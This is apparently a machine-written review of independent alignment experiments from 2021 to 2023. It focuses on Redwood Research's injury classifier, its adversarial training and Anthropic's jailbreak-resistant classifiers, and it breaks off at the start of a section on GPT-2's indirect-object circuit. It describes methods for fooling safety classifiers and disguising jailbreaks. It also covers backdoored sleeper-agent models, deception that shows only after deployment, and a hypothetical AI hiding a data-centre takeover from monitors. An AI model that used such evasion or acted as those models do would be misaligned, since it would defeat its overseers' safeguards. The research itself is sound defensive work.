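# Independent alignment experiments on open models, 2021–2023, and what held up at frontier scale

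## The groups, their models and what counts as holding up

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including in situations that training did not cover. Between 2021 and 2023, four organisations outside the large AI companies ran alignment experiments on language models: Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Conjecture and EleutherAI. They worked mostly on open models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training that determine a model's responses) anyone can download, inspect and retrain. Frontier models, the most capable at a given date, were tens to thousands of times larger, and their owners mostly kept them closed. A concern from the start was that results from small open models might reveal little about frontier models. Enough time has now passed to check this case by case.

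In October 2021 Redwood Research guessed that about 100 people worked on alignment because they feared an existential catastrophe from AI. It guessed that about 30 of them worked in dedicated alignment organisations, 30 in industry laboratories, 30 in universities and 10 independently.

### Four groups

EleutherAI is the oldest of the four. It began in July 2020 as a Discord chat server, where Connor Leahy, Leo Gao and Sid Black set out to build an open counterpart to GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI had announced that spring and kept on its own machines. Alignment research came later. The volunteers turned down early offers of money and used computing time from a Google research programme, then hardware from the cloud company CoreWeave. In early 2023 EleutherAI became a non-profit institute under Stella Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit. It shifted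 towards interpretability and alignment, reasoning that many others were now training and releasing language models.

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in April 2021, three months after leaving OpenAI, where he had led the language model alignment team. He was ARC's only member at first, but by December, according to the centre's *ARC is hiring*, it had two researchers, Christiano and Mark Xu. They wanted alignment strategies that would keep working however far developers scaled up their models. This work was theoretical and cheap. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, gave $265,000 in March 2022, and Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* grant page lists another $1.25 million over two years from that November. ARC also said it would return $1.25 million received from the foundation of the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A separate team,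 ARC Evals, ran its experiments on models. Beth Barnes started that team after she too left OpenAI in 2022, and it became an independent nonprofit, METR, in December 2023.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, had far more money. Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to it in 2021 totaling $9.42 million, followed by $10.7 million over 18 months in August 2022 and another $5.3 million later. The EA Forum entry on Redwood lists nearly $1.3 million more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In October 2021 Redwood had ten staff under Nate Thomas, Buck Shlegeris and Bill Zito. In a 2022 podcast interview, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler, who ran one of its two research teams, told Filan that it had about twelve technical staff plus interns. Redwood called its work applied alignment, meaning that theorists elsewhere would propose ways to make powerful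 systems safe and Redwood would find out what it took to make those methods work on real networks.

Conjecture, a company, started later than the other groups, forming in March 2022 with three founders and five early employees. It spent part of its first year raising investment (Conjecture, 2022). It first approached the established alignment funders, regretted the months this took, and then turned to building products and seeking venture capital. It aimed to solve alignment completely and on a short schedule, and by that standard it judged most of its first eight months a failure.

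The four groups were independent in who employed them and which models they could open, but their people and projects overlapped. Leahy and Black, two of EleutherAI's three founders, went on to found Conjecture with Gabriel Alfour. Christiano and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy both sat on Redwood's board and advised ARC Evals. Redwood's first large project was a classifier that filters violent sentences out of machine-written stories. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) credits Christiano with the idea and thanks Barnes for her advice. The model that wrote the stories was EleutherAI's GPT-Neo. Redwood's other team, on interpretability, worked with ARC on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even where people cannot check the answer. Ziegler had come from OpenAI, where he helped build GPT-3.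 Agreement between two of these groups about what matters is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

### Inside a transformer

Much of the work described below measures the internal parts of models, so readers need to know a little about how a model works. Most readers would complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2, which OpenAI released openly in 2019, starts by splitting the text into tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 entries. This sentence becomes fourteen tokens, one for each of its thirteen words and one for the comma.

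At the other end, the model outputs one number for every vocabulary entry, as a score for how well that entry would come next. These scores are logits. A standard formula turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The relative probabilities of two answers depend only on the difference between their logits. If the logit for "Mary" after the final "to" is 3 higher than the logit for "John", the model gives "Mary" about twenty times the probability of "John", because $e^3 \approx 20$. Researchers often report this logit difference as a measure of how much more likely a model is to give one answer than the other.

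Loss measures how badly the model predicted the token that came next. It is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to that token. If the text continues with "Mary" and the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. At a probability of 0.05, it is 3.0. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over billions of tokens. Researchers can also disable part of a network and measure the damage by how much the loss rises.

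Between tokens and logits lies a stack of layers, twelve of them in GPT-2 small, the smallest version. Every token position carries a vector, 768 numbers long in this model, which starts out encoding little more than which token stands there and where. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, a layer does the following at each position:

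$$x' = x + \sum_h a_h, \qquad x'' = x' + m(x')$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer, each $a_h$ is the output of one attention head, and $m$ is a small network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) that works on each position separately. Only attention heads move information between positions. A head at the final "to" assigns weights that sum to one across that position and all earlier ones, then copies information from each position in proportion to its weight. If most of the weight is on "Mary", the head can copy the name into the residual stream at the final "to", which raises the logit for "Mary". GPT-2 small has twelve heads in each layer, 144 altogether. Because every component only adds to the stream, a researcher can estimate how much each head contributed directly to the final answer.

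A component's activations are the numbers it outputs on a given input. Unlike weights, they change from one sentence to the next. Ablation means overwriting an activation to see what depends on it. The replacement can be zero, the component's average over many texts, or its value from another sentence, such as one about Anna and Tom. If ablating one head shrinks the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" from 3 to 1, the preference depended heavily on that head, at least on this sentence. The choice of replacement matters a good deal, because forcing a head to zero when it never outputs zero in normal running may do damage only because later layers have never received such an input.

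### The access gap

Every operation in the last few paragraphs, apart from reading the output, requires the weights. The main models of the period compare as follows.

| Model | Developer and date | Parameters | What outsiders got |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI, 2019 | 124 million to 1.5 billion | Weights |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, 2020 | Up to 175 billion | Text interface |
| GPT-Neo | EleutherAI, March 2021 | 125 million to 2.7 billion | Weights |
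| GPT-J | EleutherAI, June 2021 | 6 billion | Weights |
| GPT-NeoX | EleutherAI, February 2022 | 20 billion | Weights |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | Undisclosed | Text interface |
| Pythia | EleutherAI, 2023 | 70 million to 12 billion | Weights and training snapshots |

GPT-2 small could write a grammatical paragraph but soon drifted off topic. GPT-J did about as well on standard tests as the GPT-3 model closest to it in size, and could write short pieces of code. None of the open models in the table had been trained as an assistant. They continued text, so a user who wanted an answer had to write a prompt that an answer would naturally follow.

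A GPT-3 customer could send the sentence about Mary and John and see the reply, along with the probabilities of the few most likely next tokens. Customers could establish that GPT-3 gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John", but they couldn't find out which heads carried the name or what would happen without them. From late 2021 they could also pay OpenAI to fine-tune the model on their own examples, but they never received the fine-tuned weights. They also couldn't compute gradients, which show how a small change at one point in a network would alter its output. Redwood used gradients to show its human attackers which words most swayed the classifier. This was possible because the classifier was a fine-tuned copy of DeBERTa, an open model from Microsoft.

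Some outside groups also worked with large companies' models, though. Redwood used GPT-3, through the public interface, to paraphrase sentences that had fooled its classifier. ARC Evals, in partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic, had early access to GPT-4 and Claude and tested them, but did not fine-tune them. Paraphrasing and behavioural testing require only a model's inputs and outputs, so they can be done with a closed model. Limited access hindered interpretability research most, because explaining how a network reaches its answer requires examining its internals.

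In their question-and-answer session, Redwood Research's staff said they had no plans to do much theory and would depend on other laboratories to use whatever they developed. They acknowledged the argument for working inside a large company, granting that alignment research might need the latest technology and that an organisation might have to build it in house. They still bet that a focused organisation was the better choice, and guessed that alignment work in industry laboratories would vary less in value but have less upside.

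### Finding, method, practice

A result from a small model can hold up at frontier scale in three ways. The finding holds up if larger models show the same thing, for instance if they also complete the sentence about Mary using heads that do the same jobs. The method holds up if it still gives correct answers on the larger model, even if those answers differ from the small model's. The practice holds up if laboratories and evaluators adopt the way of working.

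A finding can fail in a larger model even though the method behind it still works, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose a larger model produces "Mary" through quite different wiring. The finding has failed, but if ablation revealed the new wiring, the method has held up. A method can also fail because it needs too much compute, even if the finding is still true. Ablating every pair of heads in GPT-2 small means testing about 10,000 pairs. The largest GPT-3 has 96 layers of 96 heads, which makes about 42 million pairs, and each run takes far more compute. The same regularity might exist in both networks, but pairwise ablation might be practical only in the smaller one.

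The standard for practices is looser still. ARC Evals reported that even the most capable public models failed at fairly basic steps towards copying themselves and surviving on rented servers. That finding applied only to the models of early 2023, but laboratories could keep running such tests before a release even after the result was out of date. Laboratories may also fail to adopt a method that works. Redwood's staff offered a simple model in which laboratories use a reliable alignment technique when the pressure to use it exceeds the inconvenience. Redwood meant to reduce the inconvenience by trying techniques out "in miniature", so that a laboratory would find the practical problems already solved and could hire people who had done it before. By that standard, its classifier did not have to transfer. When asked how the process would generalise, the staff said they did not expect to apply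 it to the problems they really cared about. They wanted a well-understood baseline for judging cleverer techniques, and practice at details that those techniques would share.

### Why small models, and why not

Geneticists study fruit flies because the flies breed fast and share much of their biology with people. The case for small language models is similar, and in one respect stronger, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 were designed with nearly the same architecture. GPT-2 small runs on a laptop, so a graduate student can ablate each of its heads in an afternoon, repeat the experiment with other sentences, and give it to a critic to rerun, all without needing permission. Redwood's staff also guessed, without much confidence, that the field did not yet need better models because researchers had done less than half of the alignment work that the models of 2021 made possible.

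Redwood's main expense in measuring its classifier was human labeling, with at least two labels on each of 100,033 test passages. A smaller model would not have reduced that expense.

Small models may not show the behaviour that researchers want to study. Ziegler said in his interview with Filan that most failures of the AI systems of 2022 happened because the systems were "too dumb", and that such failures would become rarer as models improved. The failures that alignment researchers fear come from a capable system that competently pursues the wrong aim, for example by taking over the data centre it runs in while making the monitoring look normal. That takes a long, coherent series of actions, which a model that can't stay coherent for a paragraph cannot produce. Experimenters therefore study stand-ins suited to the model's abilities. Redwood chose physical injury in fiction partly because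 relatively small models could handle the task acceptably.

Even there, the models' limits were hard to separate from what the team was studying. Redwood's classifiers wrongly passed as harmless a story in which priests aim deadly spells at a character called Fil, and the next lines report that a few of them "were successful". When the team had other models continue the story, a fine-tuned GPT-Neo and a mid-sized GPT-3 wrote as if nothing had happened to Fil, while the largest GPT-3 treated him as hurt. The team decided not to count such cases as serious failures, because the model writing the story had not recognized the injury either, but it said it was unsure where to draw that line.

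The weight of this objection depends on whether "most of the alignment problem occurs in miniature" in systems well short of human-level generality, a question Redwood's staff raised and left open. Redwood's own classifier had 304 million parameters. Ziegler and colleagues thought that a larger model, which they had not trained, would make far fewer mistakes but leave them in "qualitatively the same situation", because the best models of 2022 still misunderstood many things that people understand.

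## Redwood Research's injury classifier and adversarial training

Redwood wanted to use its story filter in a system that never injured a character. The injuries stood in for catastrophes, actions so damaging that an AI system must not take them even once. The team hoped to prevent these injuries through adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that make a model fail and then train the model on them.

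### High-stakes reliability

Ziegler and colleagues wanted to make a system's catastrophic outputs as rare as possible without noticeably reducing its average performance at its ordinary job, a goal they called high-stakes reliability. The system turns an input $x$ into an output $y$. During training, people can check any output they choose, recording $c(x, y) = 1$ for a catastrophe and $0$ otherwise. In deployment, this check is too slow or expensive to run every time. A company might pay people to examine tens of thousands of outputs closely, for example, but not hundreds of millions.

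Average accuracy is a poor measure of how reliably a system avoids injuries. In Redwood's test set, 2.4% of the generated sentences contained an injury, so a filter that let everything through would have been right 97.6% of the time. A system that produced one injury in every 30,000 sentences would be right 99.997% of the time, yet it would produce more than 3,000 injuries in a hundred million sentences. Ziegler told Filan that academic researchers tend to dislike benchmarks on which models already score close to the maximum. Redwood was interested in that range, where an improvement might be, for example, from 99.9% to 99.99%.

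A failure can escape testing because it is rare, or because it depends on a situation that the tests did not include. Redwood therefore measured how often the system failed on random stories and how long people took to find a failure when they searched for one. Ziegler related these measures to what a deceptive AI system might do. If the system could not tell testing from deployment, it might misbehave at random, so rarely that testers would probably never see it. If it could tell, it might wait for clear evidence that it had been deployed.

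### The generator and the filter

The story generator was EleutherAI's GPT-Neo-2.7B, which Redwood fine-tuned on fan fiction. Given three sentences of a story, it generated a fourth. The fan fiction archive held about 300 gigabytes of stories in alphabetical order, and the generator trained only on the beginning, so it often wrote about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. Ziegler conceded to Filan that this may have narrowed the range of injuries in the test.

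The filter was a DeBERTa model with 304 million parameters. It took all four sentences as input and gave a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the last one was to introduce an injury. Redwood defined an injury as any harm to a person or animal at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. A sentence also counted if it revealed that an injury already mentioned was worse than it had seemed. More than 100 people labeled examples "yes", "no" or "unsure", but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. For training, the team treated "unsure" as "yes".

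Injuries are uncommon even in spy stories, so the team used simple rules to find them, such as looking for the word "sliced" near the name of a weapon, with no mention of food. This raised the share of injuries in the first 166,210 training examples to 10%. The team then repeated the injurious examples up to five times each to increase their weight in training.

The system used rejection sampling to produce a safe sentence. The generator proposed a sentence and the classifier scored it. If the score was below a threshold, the system returned the sentence. Otherwise the generator tried again, up to 100 times. If none of these attempts scored below the threshold, the system returned nothing.

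Most of the system's reliability came from its threshold, which was between 0.17% and 0.21%. The classifier rejected any sentence it rated as having more than about a 1 in 500 chance of describing an injury. To find out how strict the threshold could be, Ziegler and colleagues had people compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones. If filtering did not harm the writing, people would prefer the filtered sentence half the time. The team chose the lowest threshold that kept this share above 48% with reasonable confidence. In the final check, people preferred the filtered sentence between 49.2% and 49.6% of the time.

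At that setting the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. A story generator can tolerate this because a story can continue in many acceptable ways, so the generator can write another sentence. Filan pointed out that some tasks allow fewer good options, such as Go, where a player has to choose from a narrow range of moves to win. Ziegler agreed, and guessed that such a strict filter would significantly hurt performance on a task like that.

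### Three rounds of attack

Redwood then tried to break the classifier, in three rounds, and added what it found to the training data each time.

Contractors began by writing stories by hand. A web page showed them the classifier's score as they typed, and they could submit a story when the score fell below 5% and they believed it still contained an injury. This produced 1,492 training examples. Other people then labeled the examples and judged only 46% of them injurious.

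Checking such stories is faster than writing them, so in the next round GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' stories, changing names and details. The team kept only the paraphrases that the classifier accepted. This added 12,514 examples, 21% of which were injurious.

For the last round, Redwood built an editing tool. Contractors started from a sentence that clearly described an injury and changed it until the classifier's injury score dropped. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score. This round added 4,904 examples, 62% of them injurious.

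Redwood also tried and failed to train a language model to write the attacks. This was difficult because no program could check whether a rewritten sentence still described an injury, and a program that could do so would have been a better classifier than the one under attack. The team rewarded the attacking model when two classifiers disagreed about a sentence, but the sentence often turned out to be harmless, and the attacks lacked variety.

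To see what each round contributed, Ziegler and colleagues trained a baseline classifier with no adversarial examples, then one more for each of the three rounds, with that round's data added. All four trained on 166,210 examples because the team removed an ordinary story for every adversarial one it added, so any improvement came from the kind of data rather than the amount.

### What the tests found

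The final test used 100,033 new story continuations, 2,447 of which contained an injury.

| Classifier | Injuries missed, of 2,447 | Estimated failure rate of the filtered system (95% interval) | Harmless sentences rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 0.0030% (0 to 0.0070%) | 25.5% |
| With manual examples | 3 | 0.0049% (0 to 0.0100%) | 27.0% |
| With paraphrases as well | 2 | 0.0034% (0 to 0.0080%) | 27.8% |
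| With tool-assisted rewrites as well | 2 | 0.0022% (0 to 0.0056%) | 24.5% |

With ordinary training and a strict threshold, the baseline classifier had already cut the rate of injuries from 2.4% to about 0.003%, a factor of 800. Adversarial training brought no measurable improvement and did no measurable harm. The lack of measurable harm was somewhat reassuring, because the adversarial examples were very unlike ordinary stories and had replaced nearly 19,000 of them.

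The misses came from only four sentences, which Ziegler and colleagues printed in an earlier draft. One referred to a character who had died, a clear injury under the rules, and only the last classifier caught it. All four classifiers passed a remark about somebody's past life, which technically implies a death. The last classifier also passed a comment that a character "didn't look so good", though the character may have been either hurt or drunk. It had therefore replaced a clear mistake with a debatable one, and the count stayed at two. One sentence is too little to draw conclusions from, but it illustrates how much the count depended on what people agreed to call an injury.

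Deliberate attacks became harder after adversarial training. With the editing tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to fool the baseline classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, they needed 20 and 44 minutes, though the 44-minute figure is imprecise (95% interval 31 to 67 minutes). Later classifiers also caught most of the examples that had fooled earlier ones, and examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on its predecessors, so training had apparently fixed existing weaknesses without introducing many new ones.

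The successful attacks also became somewhat milder. One researcher rated ten successful attacks on each classifier for how blatant the injury was, without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The most blatant one against the baseline had a character exclaim that another character's hand was his only one. The most blatant one against the final classifier only hinted that a character's father was dead, by having him appear in the afterlife.

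In the earlier draft, Redwood reported that the editing tool made fooling a classifier ten times faster. That figure came from an informal trial with a single contractor, who succeeded every 20 minutes with the tool and once in 3.5 hours without it. When the team ran a proper comparison, the tool made fooling the baseline classifier only 1.5 times faster, and the final one 1.7 times faster. Redwood still believed the tool helped much more with blatant injuries, which take many substitutions to disguise, but had not measured this.

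Attack time doubled, but one reader of Redwood's announcement had expected an improvement of many orders of magnitude, enough that an unaided person could not find failures. The reader thought the first doubling was probably the easiest. Ziegler replied that he had also hoped for more. He thought the classifier's size partly explained the result, because 4,900 tool-assisted examples are not many for a model with 304 million parameters, and larger models should learn more from each example.

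### Measuring failures this rare

The failure rates in the table are misses divided by sentences, adjusted for how often the classifier accepts continuations of each scene. Suppose it accepts nine in ten continuations of a quiet conversation but only one in ten continuations of a battle. The finished system writes one sentence for each scene, but in a random sample of accepted sentences, the conversation would appear nine times as often as the battle. The sample would underrepresent battles, where the generator often proposes injuries and the classifier has many chances to let one through.

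To correct for this, the team generated 100 further continuations of each prompt $x$ and recorded the share $\hat p(x)$ that the classifier accepted. Then they gave each accepted test sentence a weight of $1/\hat p(x)$, which is 10 for the battle and about 1.1 for the conversation. With $A$ as the set of accepted test sentences, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat F = \frac{\sum_{(x,y)\in A} c(x,y)/\hat p(x)}{\sum_{(x,y)\in A} 1/\hat p(x)}$$

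One set of labels could then serve for all four classifiers. Ziegler and colleagues warned that their intervals probably understated the true uncertainty, because the sample could have missed a few heavily weighted failures by chance.

Even with a perfect estimator, the test was far too small to compare the classifiers. Suppose that one system fails 0.003% of the time and another 0.002%, roughly the estimates for the baseline and final classifiers. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about this many labeled samples for each classifier:

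$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(p_1 + p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.00005}{0.00001^2} \approx 3.9 \text{ million}$$

At that size, the expected counts are about 118 failures for one system and 78 for the other. The gap of 39 is 2.8 times its standard deviation of 14, which is the ratio the test requires. With Redwood's 100,000 samples, the expected counts are three and two, and a gap of one is less than half its standard deviation. The test set was about forty times too small for this comparison. It could show that all four systems were very reliable on ordinary stories, but it had almost no chance of showing which was the most reliable.

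Running both classifiers on the same sentences, as Redwood did, would at least halve the number of labels needed, but labeling would still be very expensive. Redwood estimated that labeling 30,000 sentences, enough to expect one failure from the baseline system, would cost about $10,000. At that price, labeling four million would cost $1.3 million. The labels would also have to be more accurate, because when the classifiers miss only two or three injuries, a few wrong labels could change the result. Two people disagreed about 391 of the test sentences, and a third person settled each case.

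Later researchers have looked for alternatives to random sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that if a behaviour is much rarer than one in $n$, then $n$ samples will nearly always contain no instance of it, so they cannot distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. One remedy is importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to cause the behaviour and then corrects the estimate for this bias. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) credits Wu and Hilton with introducing importance sampling for language models, and instead adapts its sampling to the model's internal activations. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, by Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), presents a method that also uses activations, repeatedly shifting sampling effort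 during generation towards the partial answers that look most likely to end in the failure.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolated from smaller tests. For each query they estimated the probability that the model would produce a given bad behaviour, and found that the highest probability in a set of queries grew predictably with the size of the set. They could forecast failures at up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. That covers much, but not all, of the gap between tens of thousands of checked outputs and hundreds of millions in use.

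These methods alone would not have fixed Redwood's comparison. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* considers behaviours that a program can recognise, which in its experiments means a single next token. Redwood chose injuries because no program could reliably recognise them, and it believed real catastrophes would be just as hard to define.

### Redwood's correction

In September 2022 Redwood said publicly that its original announcement of the project had been too positive, and that it regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had accomplished. It had set out to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced text describing an injury. Random sampling still found failures, and adversarial training had not made them measurably rarer.

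Adversarial training had not eliminated blatant failures either. After the team finished the paper, a team member spent about 40 minutes using the editing tool to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier gave the sentence a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, which was low enough to pass. A reader found that GPT-3 could identify the injury if told to go through the text step by step. Redwood replied that this was unsurprising because the sentence had been written to fool a different model, and that judging GPT-3's robustness would require attacking GPT-3 with the same tools.

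The classifier had also failed to learn the adversarial examples. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it labeled more than 99% of the tool-assisted validation examples as harmless, although people had labeled most of them injurious. The very strict threshold used in the tests had hidden this. Redwood also suspected that some of the measured gain in robustness came from the classifier flagging text with telltale signs of the editing tool, without getting better at recognizing injuries in other text.

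Redwood proposed several changes for anyone trying again:

- Reward contractors for the most blatant failures they can find. Redwood had asked them to push the score as low as possible, so they naturally wrote borderline cases.
- Retrain after every small batch of attacks. Redwood had updated the classifier only once while it collected the tool-assisted examples, so contractors could reuse the same few tricks.
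- Choose a catastrophe that takes competence to bring about, so that failures do not merely reflect a model's poor understanding of the story.

For the last of these, Redwood suggested counting only injuries that the new sentence vividly describes, and training the generator itself to avoid them, so that a weak generator would rarely fail by accident. Ziegler told Filan that the team should have left a safety margin by testing itself against a narrow definition of catastrophe and training against a wider one. It had used a wide and ambiguous definition for both. He called the results "a little bit disappointing".

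Redwood thought its own mistakes could explain the weak results, so it did not conclude that adversarial training was useless. It took the results to mean that robustness is not easy to achieve, at least for a team that makes many mistakes on a hard task. It then moved on to simpler tasks in which a program could recognise every failure, to make experiments faster.

### Filters on a frontier model

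In 2025 Anthropic tested a safeguard for its Claude models that was structured much like Redwood's system, with separate classifiers that check a language model's work and block what looks harmful. It was meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer questions it has been trained to refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field such as chemical weapons. They thank Redwood's Buck Shlegeris for feedback but do not cite Redwood's paper, so it may have had little direct influence on the design.

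The researchers began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted content, such as school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote questions and answers of both kinds. The researchers had these examples translated and rephrased, and used a language model to invent new jailbreaks to add to them. Because they had requested either harmful or harmless text each time, the examples were already labeled and people did not need to judge each one. This avoided the obstacle that had defeated Redwood's automated attacker.

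One classifier scored the user's prompt, and another scored Claude's answer after every token so that it could cut the answer off partway. Sharma and colleagues had also tried fine-tuning a model on successful attacks, which is closer to the usual form of adversarial training. In preliminary experiments, the improvement did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code, which was one reason they turned to separate classifiers.

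For the main test, they invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. Nobody found a single method that got answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable as a product. Rejecting a quarter of harmless sentences was acceptable in Redwood's experiment, but users of a product need answers to their harmless questions.

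An improved version came much closer to something Anthropic could deploy. It cut the success rate of a large set of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while raising refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic then opened a version to the public for a week in February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had by the end, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The test gave attackers some help they would not have in reality, including an automatic grader that told them when an answer was detailed enough.

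Further testing showed that attackers could disguise a conversation so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful by itself. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the separate prompt and answer classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. To save computation, they then added a first classifier that uses less compute and passes on only suspicious conversations. In the final version, a probe on Claude's activations does this first screening with almost no extra computation.

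| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

A high-risk vulnerability was an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic says this version adds about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. The refusal rate of 0.05% was measured over a month of real traffic ending on January 1, 2026.

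The savings are large and clear, but the gain in security is harder to establish, for the same reason as in Redwood's test. At the rate of the oldest system in the table, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Attackers also learn from their attempts and vary in effort, so queries are not independent samples. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

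Redwood's project therefore survived mainly as a practice, in which a company trains a filter on simulated attacks, sets its threshold by weighing missed harms against lost usefulness, and pays people to break it. Like Redwood, Cunningham and colleagues report how long attackers needed. The only high-risk vulnerability in the production version took 30 hours to discover. However, Anthropic had a more modest goal than Redwood. It aimed to make sustained misuse difficult and did not claim that its system would never fail.

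### Does robustness grow with size?

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) supports Ziegler's guess that larger classifiers learn more from each adversarial example. In its experiments with classifiers made from EleutherAI's Pythia models, larger ones needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given robustness, though they used more computation. The classifiers came in eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, according to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which reanalyses the data.

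Size alone did not guarantee robustness in these experiments. When attacker and defender both doubled their computation, attacks succeeded more often, but this advantage shrank as the models grew. If the trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more computation than defending it, but the largest classifier was far smaller than a frontier model.

Sharma and colleagues found a steadier benefit from model size. They trained classifiers from five sizes of Claude 3 Sonnet on the same amount of data, and the larger ones consistently caught more attacks at a fixed rate of false alarms. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) also reports that robustness rose with capacity across 21 models that had to learn a classification task from examples in the prompt. Models that did the task poorly even without interference showed almost no robustness. There were exceptions to the trend,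 such as a 1.3-billion-parameter model that was less robust than a 590-million-parameter model from the same family.

Other comparisons found no such benefit, or the reverse. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ready-made safety classifiers, and in two families the smaller version did better. Google's ShieldGemma scored 62.4% with 2 billion parameters and 54.7% with 9 billion, while Meta's LlamaGuard scored 59.9% with 1 billion and 48.4% with 8 billion. Average accuracy was misleading here too. All ten classifiers did worse on new prompts than on prompts from public benchmarks, and the one with the highest overall accuracy had the largest drop.

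*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) examined three reward models, which score text much as Redwood's classifier did. The mid-sized one, with 3 billion parameters, was generally the most robust, and one kind of attack worked better on larger models. As far as the researchers knew, none of the three had been adversarially trained. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested chat models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that attacking larger ones took more compute, without an equivalent improvement in resistance to jailbreaks.

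These results conflict less than they seem to. The clearest benefits of size appear where researchers gave models from the same family the same training to withstand attacks. Comparisons of ready-made models mix size with differences in training, and many of those models had no training against attacks. A larger model can probably become a more robust classifier, but it still needs adversarial training. None of the experiments found a size at which attacks stopped working.

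### When adversarial training hides the problem

Redwood had suspected that its classifier learned to recognise the attacks more than the injuries. In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated a more worrying version of this in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, in one case by printing a hostile message. They then searched for other prompts that also set off the misbehaviour, and trained the models to behave well on those. The models stopped misbehaving on the prompts the search had found but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared, having learned to tell it apart from imitations.

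Because the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, the experiment does not establish how often similar behaviour would arise in ordinary training. It does show a weakness in using attack time to measure safety. Like Redwood's contractors, a tester who did not know the trigger would need longer to find a failure after the training than before, even though the model still had the planted behaviour.

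Better attacks may not be enough. Ziegler and colleagues gave the example of a model that misbehaves only when a cryptographic hash of its input begins with 80 zeros. Someone who discovered this by inspecting the weights would know the model was unsafe but would have practically no chance of constructing an input that triggers the misbehavior, and so would have no example to train on. They suggested relaxed adversarial training, in which an attacker can submit either a failing input or more general evidence that the model would fail. Such evidence would have to come from understanding what the model computes internally.

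## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), by Redwood's interpretability team, explained how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The team traced this narrow behaviour to 26 attention heads that form a circuit, meaning a subset of the model's components that carries out one task. As far as the team knew, this was the largest attempt yet to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end. Because GPT-2 small is an open model, other researchers have since been able to check much of the explanation.

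### The task and the measurements

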